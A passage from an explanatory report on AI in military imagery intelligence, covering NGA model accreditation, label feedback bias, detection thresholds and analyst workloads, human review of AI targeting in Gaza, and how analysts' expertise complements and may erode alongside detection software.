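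NGA has also begun to examine AI models and certify them for use. Its pilot programme, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, started in August 2024 and had accredited two models by May 2025, one of which Maven used. The agency set criteria for a model card, a standard document that typically describes a model's training data, test results and limits. Whitworth wanted accreditation to be "swift and repeatable". NGA has been setting up training to help developers and users judge the risks of AI in GEOINT.

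Accreditation is useful to an analyst if the card lists the conditions under which the model was tested. If it lists no test on netted ships, for example, the analyst would know to search the piers by eye. But accreditation applies to one version of a model, and each retraining produces a new one. Fully reviewing every version would slow the feedback, while reviewing none would soon leave the accreditation out of date. A sensible compromise would be to run each new version on the same test images and send it back for review only if it does worse on some of them. NGA's public accounts don't explain how it handles this.

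The problem is worse for models that soldiers build themselves. NGA has a field system, GAMBLER, that lets troops label pictures from their own drones and train a model on a new kind of object in hours or days instead of months. But they will have few labels, and the people who check the model may be the ones who built it.

### What the model never learns

To see how feedback can go wrong, suppose 1,000 frigates appear in a month of port images, 800 in the open and 200 under netting. The model boxes 90% of the open ones and 10% of the netted ones, and it draws 300 false boxes. Analysts are busy, so they check only the boxes.

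| | In the open | Under netting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frigates | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Boxed and confirmed | 720 | 20 | 740 |
| Missed, so no label | 80 | 180 | 260 |

The model's recall is 74%. The analysts' work is still useful because the 300 rejected boxes are examples of what the model confuses with a frigate, and retraining on them may well raise its precision. But netted ships make up a fifth of the real frigates and under 3% of the confirmed ones, so the analysts' work adds almost no new information about the ships the model is bad at finding.

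Retraining may even give the model wrong information, because training software for object detection usually treats any unlabelled part of an image as background. The 180 missed ships under netting would then go into training as background, against 20 correctly labelled as frigates. The retrained model could easily box fewer netted ships than before, which would leave fewer correct examples for the next round.

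Testing against the confirmed labels also favors the old model, which scores 100% recall because every label began as one of its own boxes. If a better model finds the same 740 ships and another 130 under netting, those 130 count as false alarms because they have no labels, and the better model looks worse.

Analysts can add errors through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag something, without enough checking. If they accept one in ten of the 300 false boxes, 30 ferries and coastguard cutters will be labelled "frigates" in the training data. The next model will then give similar ships higher scores, and analysts are less likely to question high scores.

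Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this happens in Maven, since NGA doesn't publish recall figures. It depends largely on how often analysts search outside the detection boxes and record what they find. Baker describes analysts putting their own expertise into an image, which suggests that some do. But with millions of detections a day and a growing number of images, they seem unlikely to manage it for most images.

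### Keeping the feedback honest

The remedy that takes the least work is to record where each label came from. With the "origin" field, developers can give extra weight to ships that analysts found without a cue. With the "area searched" field, they can set the training software to ignore any part of an image that nobody searched, instead of treating it as background. In the example, this would keep the 180 missed ships from making the model worse, though it wouldn't help the model find them.

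To find the targets a model misses, an agency can pick images at random and have analysts search them completely before seeing the model's boxes. Comparing the two sets of results gives a fair estimate of recall. At forty minutes a port and eight frigates in each, fifty ports would take about 33 hours and yield 400 frigates. If the model had found 296 of them, its recall would be 74%, give or take about four percentage points. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger, because ships in the same picture share the same weather and lighting. Rare targets, such as a missile launcher in a desert, would take far more time, and the agency would have to sample likely places more heavily and correct for that in the calculation.

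Analysts miss things too, so a second reader helps. Suppose one analyst finds 360 ships, another finds 350, and 315 are on both lists. A method biologists use to estimate animal populations puts the total at 360 × 350 ÷ 315 = 400 ships. The two analysts found 395 between them, so both missed about five. The method assumes that one analyst's misses don't predict the other's. But good camouflage netting tends to hide a ship from both analysts, so the true number of missed ships is probably higher.

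Some images from this blind search should go into a test set that developers never train on and never fill with confirmed detections. NGA could also use the set for accreditation. It would need regular additions because navies change their paint and netting.

Other sensors can also reveal misses. If a receiver picks up a frigate's radar at a berth where the model saw nothing, an analyst should look at the image again. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he wants several sources to overlap before anyone calls an identification positive, and the same overlap could supply labels. Overlap won't help with a ship that is both hidden and silent. For those ships, developers can make artificial images of frigates under netting, and NGA says it is exploring synthetic labels. The usefulness of these images depends on how accurately developers imagine the netting.

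### Analysis that arrives already done

NGA also buys analysis of commercial satellite images from companies. Its Luno contracts cover subjects such as economic activity, and one awarded in 2025 pays the company Ursa $13.8 million to track oil production and storage. Sandra Auchter, the agency's head of commercial operations, said in 2026 that 85 to 90% of the Luno contracts so far use computer vision, machine learning or other AI, according to Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*.

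Under these contracts, a company's own analysts may review its model's output before NGA receives anything. An NGA analyst who gets a count of full oil tanks needs to know whether a person at the company checked it and how often the company's model is wrong. If NGA turned such counts into labels without finding this out, its own models would learn from the company's errors. Models that two companies trained on the same public images could also make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

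Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, named Luno as a model for using commercial GEOINT, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). He said that recent intelligence failures in support of Ukraine were "almost never collection failures" and came from poor integration, and he called for common AI and data standards. Common standards for labels would have to begin with shared names for objects. Germany calls its largest warships frigates, although they are about the size of many other navies' destroyers, so a model trained on both German and American labels could learn two names for the same kind of ship.

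## How do thresholds and queues decide what an analyst sees?

Better labels can improve a model, but someone still has to choose its threshold. That choice and the analysts' available hours determine most of the outcome before anyone looks at an image. The numbers below are invented.

### The size of the queue

Suppose software picks out 1,000,000 candidate objects a day and 1,000 of them are real targets, a prevalence of 0.1%. The analyst's queue consists of the true detections plus the false alarms. Its size depends on recall and on the false-positive rate, the share of non-targets that the model passes on. SAIP's target-likeness score, for instance, passed 30 of 905 clutter objects, or about 3%.

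queue = N × [r × p + f × (1 − p)]

Here N is the number of candidates, r is recall, p is prevalence and f is the false-positive rate. The first term in the brackets gives the true detections and the second gives the false alarms. Precision is the first term divided by the sum of the two:

precision = (r × p) / [r × p + f × (1 − p)]

If a low threshold gives 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the model flags 900 of the 1,000 targets and 9,990 of the 999,000 other objects. The queue is then 10,890 items, and precision is about 8%. At 30 seconds an item, reviewing the queue takes about 91 analyst-hours a day.

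Suppose a higher threshold gives 75% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The queue then contains 750 true detections and 999 false alarms, or 1,749 items. Precision rises to 43% and review takes about 15 hours, but the model misses 250 targets instead of 100.

Even a false-positive rate of 1% leads to a queue that is 92% false alarms, because there are 999 non-targets for every target. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews software that screens warnings of network attacks and identifies low prevalence as a main cause of analyst overload. It cites measurements from one large centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. If a filter with the low-threshold settings above screened those alerts, about one item in 112 in its queue would be real.

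Precision also falls where targets are rarer, as in the fishing harbour. At the higher threshold, it drops from 43% to 7% if only 100 of the million candidates are real. A false-positive rate can also mislead, because it depends on what the software counts as a candidate. A system that lists ten million patches of empty sea and passes on 0.1% of them gives analysts as many false alarms as one that lists a million objects and passes on 1%.

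### What a team can do with thirty hours

Suppose the team has six analysts who can each spend five hours a day on cues, a total of 30 hours. At the higher threshold, they finish in half that time. At the low threshold, they have about a third of the hours they need, so they can either leave most of the queue unread or spend ten seconds on each item. The table assumes that an analyst recognises 90% of the real targets when spending 30 seconds on each item and 70% when spending ten.

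| Use of the 30 hours | Items examined | Real targets among them | Real targets recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, in order of arrival | 3,600 | 298 | 268 |
| Low threshold, ten seconds an item | 10,890 | 900 | 630 |
| Higher threshold | 1,749 | 750 | 675 |
| Low threshold, highest scores first | 3,600 | about 780 | about 702 |

The model with 90% recall gives the worst result in the table if analysts take items as they arrive. In the first row, the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, which Ndichu and colleagues call the "uninvestigated rate", is 67%. A manager who looked only at the model's recall would not know this.

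The last row uses priority ranking. The first 1,749 items are the ones that would have passed the higher threshold, and they contain 750 targets. Analysts then have time for 1,851 of the other 9,141 items. If the remaining 150 targets were spread evenly through those 9,141, the analysts would reach about 30 of them. They should find more, because items with higher scores are more often real. With ranking, the analysts' hours set the cut-off, and the official threshold matters little as long as it is low enough. For this reason, Ndichu and colleagues recommend judging a ranking by the part of the list that analysts can get through in a day.

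Frigates under netting tend to get low scores, so in a ranked list they sit at the bottom every day and no analyst reaches them. Ranking by score alone also treats all targets as equally important. A possible missile launcher with a 20% chance of being real may deserve attention before a truck with a 90% chance. The software can rank by chance multiplied by importance, but this works only if its scores behave like probabilities, so that about 20% of the objects scored at 0.2 turn out to be real.

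Lowering the threshold adds 9,141 items, of which 150, or one in 61, are targets. An analyst therefore spends about half an hour on each extra target, compared with 70 seconds for each of the first 750. Half an hour is worth spending on a mobile missile launcher but is probably too long for a parked lorry, which suggests that each kind of object should have its own threshold.

When a team doesn't openly choose a threshold, each analyst tends, in effect, to set a private one, and nobody measures its recall. According to Ndichu and colleagues, security analysts facing long streams of mostly false alerts write blanket rules to suppress them, skim by severity and rely too heavily on the severity scores from their tools. Skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots.

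### Serial review and double reading

In a serial chain, each stage works only on what the previous stage passed on, so the chain's recall is the product of the stages' recalls. Suppose the first search lists 95% of the real targets as candidates, the threshold keeps 90% of those, and the analyst recognises 90% of the real targets that reach them. The chain's recall is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 77%. Even a perfect analyst would raise it only to 86%. Adding a supervisor to check the analyst's work would, if anything, lower recall, since the supervisor can reject real targets but never sees the ones lost earlier.

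Serial review is much better at removing false alarms. If analysts at the higher threshold accept 2% of the 999 false alarms, about 20 get through alongside 675 real targets, and precision rises from 43% to 97%.

In independent double reading, an analyst searches the same imagery without seeing the machine's detections, and someone then compares the two lists. If anything on either list goes forward, an object is missed only when both the machine and the analyst miss it. A machine that misses 25% and an analyst who misses 20% would together miss 5% (25% × 20%), for a recall of 95%. If an object had to be on both lists, recall would be only 60% (75% × 80%), though there would be far fewer false alarms. Some teams might therefore send the disagreements to a third reader.

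As with two human readers, though, the machine's and the analyst's misses probably overlap. If the analyst misses half of the 250 targets that the machine missed, combined recall is 87.5%, still well above the machine's 75%.

The main objection to double reading is the labor it takes. At 30 seconds each, examining all million candidates once would take about 8,300 analyst-hours a day. An agency can staff this only at selected places, such as a few naval ports where missing a ship would have serious consequences. The analyst also has to finish searching before seeing the model's boxes, or automation bias may turn the second search into a check of the first. A second model takes less labor and can serve as the second reader if it was trained on different labels.

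### Passing uncertain cases to people

A single threshold divides objects into those that analysts see and those they don't. A deferral model uses two thresholds. The software discards objects with very low scores, accepts those with very high scores, and defers the rest to a person.

The two thresholds can come from a comparison of costs. Measure everything in reviews, so that one analyst looking at one item costs 1. Let m be the cost of missing a real target, w the cost of a wrong entry in the record, and q the probability that the object is real. If the analyst is always right, then:

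- the software should discard the object if q × m is less than 1, that is, if q is below 1/m;
- the software should accept it if (1 − q) × w is less than 1, that is, if q is above 1 − 1/w.

If a miss is as bad as 200 reviews and a wrong entry is as bad as 20, analysts should see every item with a probability between 0.5% and 95%. If the team doesn't have time to review all of those items, the lower limit has to rise, however bad a miss is.

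In the worked example, suppose the 600 highest-scoring items contain 588 real targets and 12 mistakes. Accepting them all without review would save five hours, enough to review another 600 items further down the list, which would contain about ten more real targets. It would also leave the 12 mistakes in the record, unseen by any person. If analysts recognise 90% of real targets, as the table assumes, reviewing the first 600 would lead them to reject about 59 real ones, so the review could do more harm than good. This probably overstates the harm, since the highest-scoring objects are usually the easiest to recognise.

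Some models learn when to defer to a person by comparing their own likely errors with those of the people available. Ndichu and colleagues include a 2025 design of this kind, *Learning to Defer with Human Feedback*, among their 87 core studies. They warn that only a few of those studies come from working security centres, so there is little evidence that such methods last in daily use.

Deferral has two weaknesses that no choice of penalties will fix. A model can be confidently wrong, so if a frigate under netting scores 0.001, the software will treat it as an easy case and not defer it. The deferred items are also the hard ones, so they can take longer to review. If they take 90 seconds each instead of 30, a queue estimated at ten hours will take thirty.

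### Checking the discards

Blind searches of whole images give a fair estimate of recall, but they are slow. A narrower check is to have people look at some of the objects that the software dropped. At the higher threshold, the software drops 998,251 objects a day, including the 250 missed targets. If analysts checked a random 3,000 of the dropped objects and found no target, the team would learn very little.

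If a share s of the discards are real targets, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n discards is about (1 − s)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives s of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. For n = 3,000, s is 0.1%, or roughly 1,000 of the 998,251 discards. So if the sample contains no real targets, there could still be about 1,000 misses at 95% confidence, four times the real number and as many as all the real targets that day. With 250 misses, an audit of this size would find none almost half the time. It would also take 25 hours, longer than reviewing the queue.

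A clean sample would need about 12,000 items, or 100 hours of work, to bring the upper limit down to 250. The team can get a better estimate with much less work by sampling more heavily near the threshold. The 9,141 objects between the two thresholds are less than 1% of the discards but contain 150 of the 250 misses. After finishing the queue, the team has about 15 hours left, enough for 1,800 items. If it takes 800 of these from just below the threshold, it should find about 13 targets. Each of the 800 represents 11.4 objects, so the estimate for the whole strip is 13 × 11.4, or about 150. A single day's estimate could easily be off by about 70 in either direction, but it improves over a week.

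The other 1,000 items should come from the remaining 989,110 discards. A single day's sample will usually contain no targets and prove almost nothing. Analysts would also find about 16 more targets a day if they spent those hours on items just below the threshold. The sample is still necessary because no other part of the audit would reveal targets that the system confidently discarded. If the team finds no target in 30 days of such samples, the upper limit on missed targets in this group falls to about 100 a day.

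When the deep sample turns up a target, that one object stands for nearly 1,000 others, so the estimate jumps. The team shouldn't discard the result as a fluke. A sensible response would be to take a larger sample of similar objects, such as everything with a low score that is moored at a naval pier.

An audit of discards covers only objects that the software listed as candidates. If the first search never picked out a dark tank in a wood, the tank isn't among the discards, and only an analyst searching the whole image can find it. The auditors also miss things, so the true number of misses is probably a little higher than the estimate.

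### When each item gets seconds

When analysts don't have enough hours, the easiest thing to cut is the time they spend on each item. The official description of the chain needn't change, since a person still approves everything. The best-known public dispute about this concerns Israel's choice of targets in Gaza. The tools there combine several kinds of source, unlike a single-discipline imagery chain, and the result may be an air strike on a person. But the dispute is also about how much a reviewer adds in a short time.

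Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender as software that scores residents of Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Officers reportedly set the score above which the army can mark someone as a target. Human Rights Watch concluded from an Israeli officer's presentation that Lavender, or a tool with the same underlying technology, learns from a set of suspected members and a much larger set of people whose status is unconfirmed. These data include no confirmed civilians, so someone has to check a sample of the results by hand to measure the false-positive rate.

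According to anonymous sources whose account appeared in Ynet, the intelligence unit's random check put Lavender's accuracy at 90%, and the army then approved its extensive use. UPI (2024) relayed The Guardian's report that the army had used the Lavender database to identify 37,000 alleged Hamas targets. If 90% was the share of marked people who really were members, about 3,700 of the 37,000 weren't. When a false alarm can lead to someone's death, checking the people marked matters more than auditing discards for real targets that the software missed.

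The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call first published the testimony about review times in April 2024. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists early in the war and did not have to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone. One source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, to make sure the person was male. An officer quoted by UPI said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation.

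Checking the target's sex can remove a woman whom the software marked by mistake, but not a man, such as a civilian who shares a chat group with a fighter. Nothing the officer looks at in those 20 seconds shows whether the man belongs to an armed group.

The officer in UPI's account handled dozens of targets a day. Thirty-six targets at 20 seconds each take twelve minutes, so a lack of time doesn't seem enough to explain the officer's speed. Another officer described constant pressure from superiors for more targets, which may explain it better.

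Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues more broadly that one can learn little from a human signature about who is being killed, or why, when software produces thousands of targets and people approve them in seconds. He cites the army's count of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days, more than twice the number in the whole 51-day war of 2014. That is about 430 a day. Reviewing each for half an hour would have taken about 43 people working five hours a day, which an army could manage. So the total alone doesn't show that reviews were brief, and the evidence for that is the testimony.

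The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejects this account. In a statement first published in 2024 and updated in October 2026, it said that analysts must independently examine the basis of any suggestion from the software, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike (IDF, 2024). It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that a person's presence in it can't be the sole basis for an attack. An Israeli military source in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* described five stages, including planning, legal review and a last look at real-time information.

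That source was responding to *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary in which, according to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff describe the air campaign. He said the interviewees typically knew only the first stage. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* also faults the film for not verifying testimony independently and notes that the 24 people speak about different subjects, so they don't all corroborate one another.

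The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army describes its rules and the officers describe what they did, mostly early in the war. An analyst can be under orders to examine each target independently and still spend 20 seconds on it. The five stages of approval may not amount to five checks, since a stage reduces false alarms only if its reviewers re-examine whether the identification is right. The source in JNS says that the legal advisers do review the intelligence as well as the plan, so they may have caught some errors. Settling the matter would require figures on how many proposed targets each stage rejected and how long it took over them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the army's systems. The Jerusalem Post, relaying The Washington Post, reported that senior officers debated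 whether the software's recommendations got enough scrutiny.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" hides this problem. The title, adapted from "greenwashing", refers to using a person's presence to make a system sound safer than anyone has shown it to be. A typical definition of "human in the loop" requires only human input "at some level", which a 20-second glance would satisfy. The paper proposes asking instead who is involved, what they can see, when they can step in and whether stepping in changes anything. It also identifies a legal incentive to add a nominal reviewer, because some European data-protection rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and adding one can take a system outside those rights. The paper offers an argument without new measurements and can't show that any particular review is empty,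 but it suggests that an intelligence agency could measure how often reviewers overrule the machine.

The overrule rate is hard to interpret without knowing the precision of the queue. At 8% precision, an analyst who approved everything would fill the reports with false alarms, and someone would notice within a day. At 90% precision, the same analyst would be right nine times in ten and could pass for a careful reviewer. An agency can tell the difference by planting known errors, for example by mixing 50 objects it knows to be ferries into a queue of supposed frigates without telling the analysts which they are. A reviewer who rejects 45 of them is doing useful work, while one who rejects five is adding very little. At 30 seconds per object, the test takes 25 minutes. The software has to withdraw any planted object that the analyst approves before it reaches the next stage.

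## What do analysts add to data a machine has already processed?

Planting known ferries in an analyst's queue tests only whether the analyst rejects false detections. Analysts also identify the type of vehicle in a detection box, notice when something is missing, and decide when one image isn't enough. An invented example shows how each of these tasks changes the report.

### Twelve vehicles at a garrison

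A satellite photographs an army garrison on 10 March. A vehicle-detection model marks twelve boxes on the image, so without an analyst the report would read, "Twelve vehicles were at the garrison." The model also marked twelve a week earlier, so software that compares the counts raises no alert.

The analyst first checks the boxes and rejects two that hold shipping containers about as long as a truck. The sentence becomes "Ten vehicles were at the garrison." The two rejections also give the developers useful labels.

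Next, the analyst identifies the type of each vehicle. Six of the ten have tracks, a turret near the back and a long barrel, so they are self-propelled howitzers. The other four are cargo trucks. A battery in this army has six howitzers, so the analyst can also suggest a unit: "Six howitzers, probably one battery, and four cargo trucks were at the garrison."

A detector marks only the objects that are present. An analyst who knows that a garrison keeps twelve howitzers in marked bays also sees that six bays are empty. The other six objects in the detector's count are four trucks, which normally stand in a shed, and two containers. The analyst can then report, "Six of the garrison's twelve howitzers were present, with four cargo trucks."

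Empty bays may be routine, since batteries leave to train. Past observations show five departures in the previous year, none longer than four days. The six bays were full on 3 March and empty on 4 March, so this absence has lasted at least six days. The analyst adds, "The other six have been away since 4 March, longer than on any exercise in the past year."

Two of the remaining howitzers are probably decoys. Snow fell on the night of 4 March, and a picture from the next day shows eight empty bays. By 6 March two of the eight held howitzers again, yet there were no tracks in the snow in front of them. A howitzer weighs tens of tonnes and would have left tracks. A few soldiers could carry an inflatable copy into place, leaving footprints too small to see in the picture. The report now lists four howitzers, two probable decoys and eight howitzers missing. The decoys also make the long absence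 look more serious, because the army probably wants someone to think the guns are still there.

The analyst can ask for further collection. A thermal image taken before dawn might distinguish a steel hull, which holds heat overnight, from a thin shell. A picture of the usual firing range would show whether the guns are training there. Each request uses satellite time that others also want, so the analyst has to judge which image could change the report. The analyst asks for the range first, since howitzers there would again suggest an exercise. The next morning's picture shows that the range is empty.

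Finally, the analyst states what the findings mean and how sure they are:

"At least six, and probably eight, of the garrison's twelve howitzers have left since 3 March. Two probable decoys stand in their bays. The usual firing range is empty, so the departure is probably not a routine exercise. Confidence is high that at least six howitzers have left and moderate that the two objects are decoys."

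The report still relies on imagery alone, so an all-source analyst would have to work out where the guns went and who ordered the move. But a person looking only at the 10 March picture could have made only the first two changes with any confidence. The others required older pictures, knowledge of how this army trains, and a suspicion that someone might be trying to fool the satellite.

### How analysts know what is unusual

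Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong, in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, studied what experienced analysts do at such moments. They used cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for uncovering what skilled people notice and decide while working. They interviewed seven defence intelligence analysts by video for 30 to 45 minutes each, and excluded one whose role was very different. Each analyst described a memorable task from start to finish. One researcher then sorted the remarks into themes and drew a diagram of each analyst's decisions, which the analyst checked.

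The six analysts worked on different subjects but described similar thinking. Something prompts the work, such as a customer's question or an odd detail in a report. The analyst recognises what kind of problem it is, fills the gaps with intuition, follows lines of inquiry, tests the resulting idea and makes a claim. The steps overlap and can repeat. One analyst compared the early part to being a family doctor, who finds nothing wrong in most cases and investigates the few that seem different.

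Some of the work analysts described would be hard to see in a finished report. One got out of a dead end by discarding information that was "from a different jigsaw". Another asked a colleague to play devil's advocate. They also refined the customer's question. One analyst thought that customers probably don't know exactly what they need. For example, a commander who asks how many vehicles are at the garrison may really want to know whether its guns could reach the border.

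The interviews are good evidence of how analysts understand their own work, but weaker evidence that they do it well, because they didn't measure how often the analysts' intuition was right. Only six analysts took part, and each described a task they remembered well, which probably leaves out much routine work. They worked mostly from reports and databases, so applying the findings to imagery analysis is an inference.

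Guidance from Dstl, where Hepenstal worked, is more favourable to intuition. It draws on research into people such as firefighters and surgeons, who often recognise a situation as similar to an earlier one and imagine how the same response would turn out, rather than comparing options one by one. Dstl says it is currently easier to build AI for structured methods of analysis than for this kind of recognition. Some analysts told its researchers that working with AI felt like "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius".

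The guidance also mentions evidence on the other side, from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who showed in 1954 that experts were wrong more often than systems on problems with a known correct answer. Dstl replies that intelligence problems often have no known answer, but that also makes it hard for analysts to learn from their mistakes. At the garrison, a sharper picture would soon show whether the analyst had mistaken a truck for a howitzer, but the analyst might never learn whether the long absence was really an exercise that overran. It therefore seems reasonable to trust experienced analysts more on vehicle types than on what is normal for a place, unless they have a record of checking such judgements later.

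For similar reasons, Dstl found controlled experiments less useful than it had hoped. Few analysts are free to take part, and nobody can know what would have happened after a different decision. Dstl recommends trying software in real work and asking the users for feedback, for instance with a short questionnaire on how demanding the task was. This can reveal that a tool exhausts analysts, but a tool that is easy to use can still lead them to the wrong answer.

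### What an analyst needs in order to contest a detection

Suppose the model gives one of the two decoys a score of 0.87. To challenge that score, the analyst needs to know what in the picture raised it, which other answers came close, and whether the training pictures included decoys or snow. The score contains none of this information. If the developers have calibrated it well, it means that 87% of objects with similar scores in their test pictures were howitzers. If those pictures contained no decoys, the figure doesn't apply to a garrison that may be using them.

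A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of a picture that affected the result most. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, discusses such maps for game-playing systems. Its *AI and System Developers* warns that people find them intuitive but that they create a mismatch between what the user understands and what the system does. A heat map of the decoy would highlight the turret and barrel, just as it would on a real howitzer, because the decoy's maker copied them.

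*Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis*, the work by Baber, McCormick and Apperley behind that guide, says that an explanation requires two parties to agree on which features matter and why, and that this depends on what each knows. An explanation also includes a belief about why certain features occur together and a policy that connects the belief to action. The analyst accepts that the object has a turret and barrel but disputes their relevance because there are no tracks in the snow. A heat map cannot show that the tracks are missing.

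Analysts can learn more about a model's score by asking "what if" questions. CREST gives the example of someone refused a bank loan, who could ask what would happen if their outgoings were lower. Similarly, the analyst could cover the bay markings in the image and run the model again. If the score falls from 0.87 to 0.35, that suggests much of it came from where the object was parked, and that anything howitzer-shaped in a bay would score well. It doesn't prove this, because a model can give odd results when part of an image is covered.

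Such checks take time. In the earlier example of a 1,749-item queue, the team had about 15 hours to spare each day. If analysts contested 5% of the items and spent five minutes on each, they would need a little over seven hours, so the team has time for the checks if analysts limit them to real disagreements. Dstl similarly says that AI may cut a decision from weeks to minutes, but that people then spend some of the saved time working out how it got the answer.

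How much explanation a result needs also depends on how someone will use it. CREST's *Why AI Systems Need to Explain Themselves* argues that an explanation should cover the consequences of a decision as well as the data and algorithm behind it. A score of 0.87 may be enough explanation for one entry in a weekly count but far too little for a strike.

It is unfair to expect a full explanation from software when people can't always give one. Dstl acknowledges that experts often struggle to put what they know into words. A colleague who says "that looks like a decoy" may not be able to say much more, but the analyst can ask follow-up questions and may know how often that colleague is right. For a model, the nearest equivalent is a record of its results under similar conditions. If the developers had tested it on 60 howitzers in snow and it had found 52, but they had never tested it on decoys,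 knowing this would probably help the analyst more than a heat map would.

### Machines for familiar places, analysts for unfamiliar ones

NGA analysts may spend as much as half their time on familiar activity in places that everybody is already watching. Susan Kalweit gave this estimate as the agency's director of analysis, according to Lopez, in *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*. She divided the work by whether the place and the activity were known. The garrison's army could supply an example of each kind:

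| | Known activity | Unknown activity |
|---|---|---|
| Known place | Howitzers in their usual bays | Soldiers putting decoys in the bays |
| Unknown place | Howitzers in a forest clearing | Earthworks in a desert that match no known kind of site |

Kalweit most wanted analysts to look for the unexpected, but they spent less than 10% of their time on it. In a group of 100 analysts, that would be equivalent to fewer than ten people on this work, while up to 50 watched familiar activity. She thought machines could take over routine monitoring, including change detection and object identification. If software took over four-fifths of the familiar work, up to 40 people could move to looking for the unexpected, making that group about five times as large.

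This division of work also suits the way models learn. Developers can train a model on thousands of pictures of the same vehicles at familiar places, but they have much less training data for an object nobody has labelled. CREST's *AI and Senior Managers* (2021) adds that a model built on data from one period may not give relevant results later, which is a problem if an army changes its equipment or habits.

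One difficulty, though, is that an agency might use the saved hours on more pictures of familiar places, much as the Air Force's expert panel expected in 2005. Another is that the most unusual thing in the garrison example happened at one of its most familiar places. An army that knows a satellite passes over its main garrison has much more reason to put decoys there than in a desert that nobody watches.

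So an agency probably shouldn't divide the work by place alone. Software could count howitzers at the garrison every day, while a person looks whenever the count, the positions or the length of an absence is unusual. This arrangement still depends on local knowledge. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence* reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, studied machine learning as a way of sorting material for analysts. The institute found that much depends on the analyst's expertise and that anyone introducing such tools needs to understand the conditions analysts work in.

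### Whether analysts would lose the skill

The analyst knew from past observations that six days was a long absence, and knew from past work what to look for in them. The objection to giving software the familiar places is that analysts learn what is familiar through routine reading. The interviews support this. Hepenstal and colleagues concluded that analysts build the knowledge they need to notice something unusual by reading reports over time. For other skills, they pointed to discussion with colleagues, refining customers' questions and having to defend a conclusion.

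Suppose a new analyst reads three pictures of the garrison a week, about 150 a year, and six of them show something odd. If software did the routine reading and forwarded only those six and a dozen false alarms, the analyst would see 18 pictures a year. That would be enough to learn what a departure from normal looks like, but not how the garrison looks in an ordinary week in November.

An earlier plan for AI in intelligence has the same problem. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) compares an analyst working alone with one working alongside AI. The analyst working alone builds expertise "when time permits" by visiting policymakers, trying new tools and exploring new theories. In the future version, AI tracks the theories and flags information that doesn't fit any of them, and the analyst considers whether a new one is needed. That would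 be hard to judge for an analyst who has stopped reading about the existing theories.

The loss might also be hard to notice. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay in the CIA's journal, Edmondson argues that digital platforms that reward speed can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that this pressure rarely causes immediate errors. If so, an agency could automate its routine reading and see no harm for years, because the analysts checking the software would still be people who had learned the work without it.

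The objection is plausible, but the interviews show how analysts think they gained their skill, not whether they lose it when software takes over routine work. Routine work also teaches less as it goes on, since an analyst who has seen a hundred pictures of a full pier probably learns little from the thousandth.

Analysts can keep a small share of the routine reading. On a team that watches 20 sites, software could check every site each day while analysts read two in full, chosen at random. At 40 minutes a site, this takes 80 minutes a day, and each site gets a full reading about once every ten working days. If the analysts read before seeing the model's boxes, they also provide the blind search needed to estimate its recall. This leaves them 80 fewer minutes a day for unfamiliar places.

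Analysts can also learn from archives. A new analyst could go through 200 old pictures of the garrison in order, at two minutes each, in under seven hours. If they wrote down what they expected before looking at each new picture, they would get feedback faster than in live work. But archives may contain little of the reasoning behind old reports. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* says that finished documents usually don't include the hypotheses an analyst considered or the source biases they weighed, and argues that AI tools could record these steps. A record of why someone first thought the decoys were real would be useful for teaching.

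Software could do some of the teaching. Hepenstal and colleagues suggest that alerts should include information about what is typical, and that a system could present arguments against an analyst's hypothesis so that the analyst has to defend it. They warn that analysts can neither apply their expertise to a bare result nor learn from it. Learning is therefore a second reason to want explanations. According to Lopez, Kalweit said NGA's most consistent successes came when developers worked side by side with analysts or image scientists. Analysts working this way would also see where the software fails.

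Intelligence relied on delegation before it used software. In *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin defines intelligence as decision makers delegating their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. A military planner can't inspect an enemy's missiles in person, so other people photograph them. On this definition, an analyst who relies on software to read satellite pictures of the garrison resembles a commander who relies on the analyst to read them, and commanders manage without learning to do it themselves.

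Analysts, unlike software, answer for mistakes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as a division of tasks. An agency can have software count howitzers, but the analyst who signs the report still has to defend the count if a commander questions it, and needs enough skill to tell when it is wrong.

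### How much current models could take over

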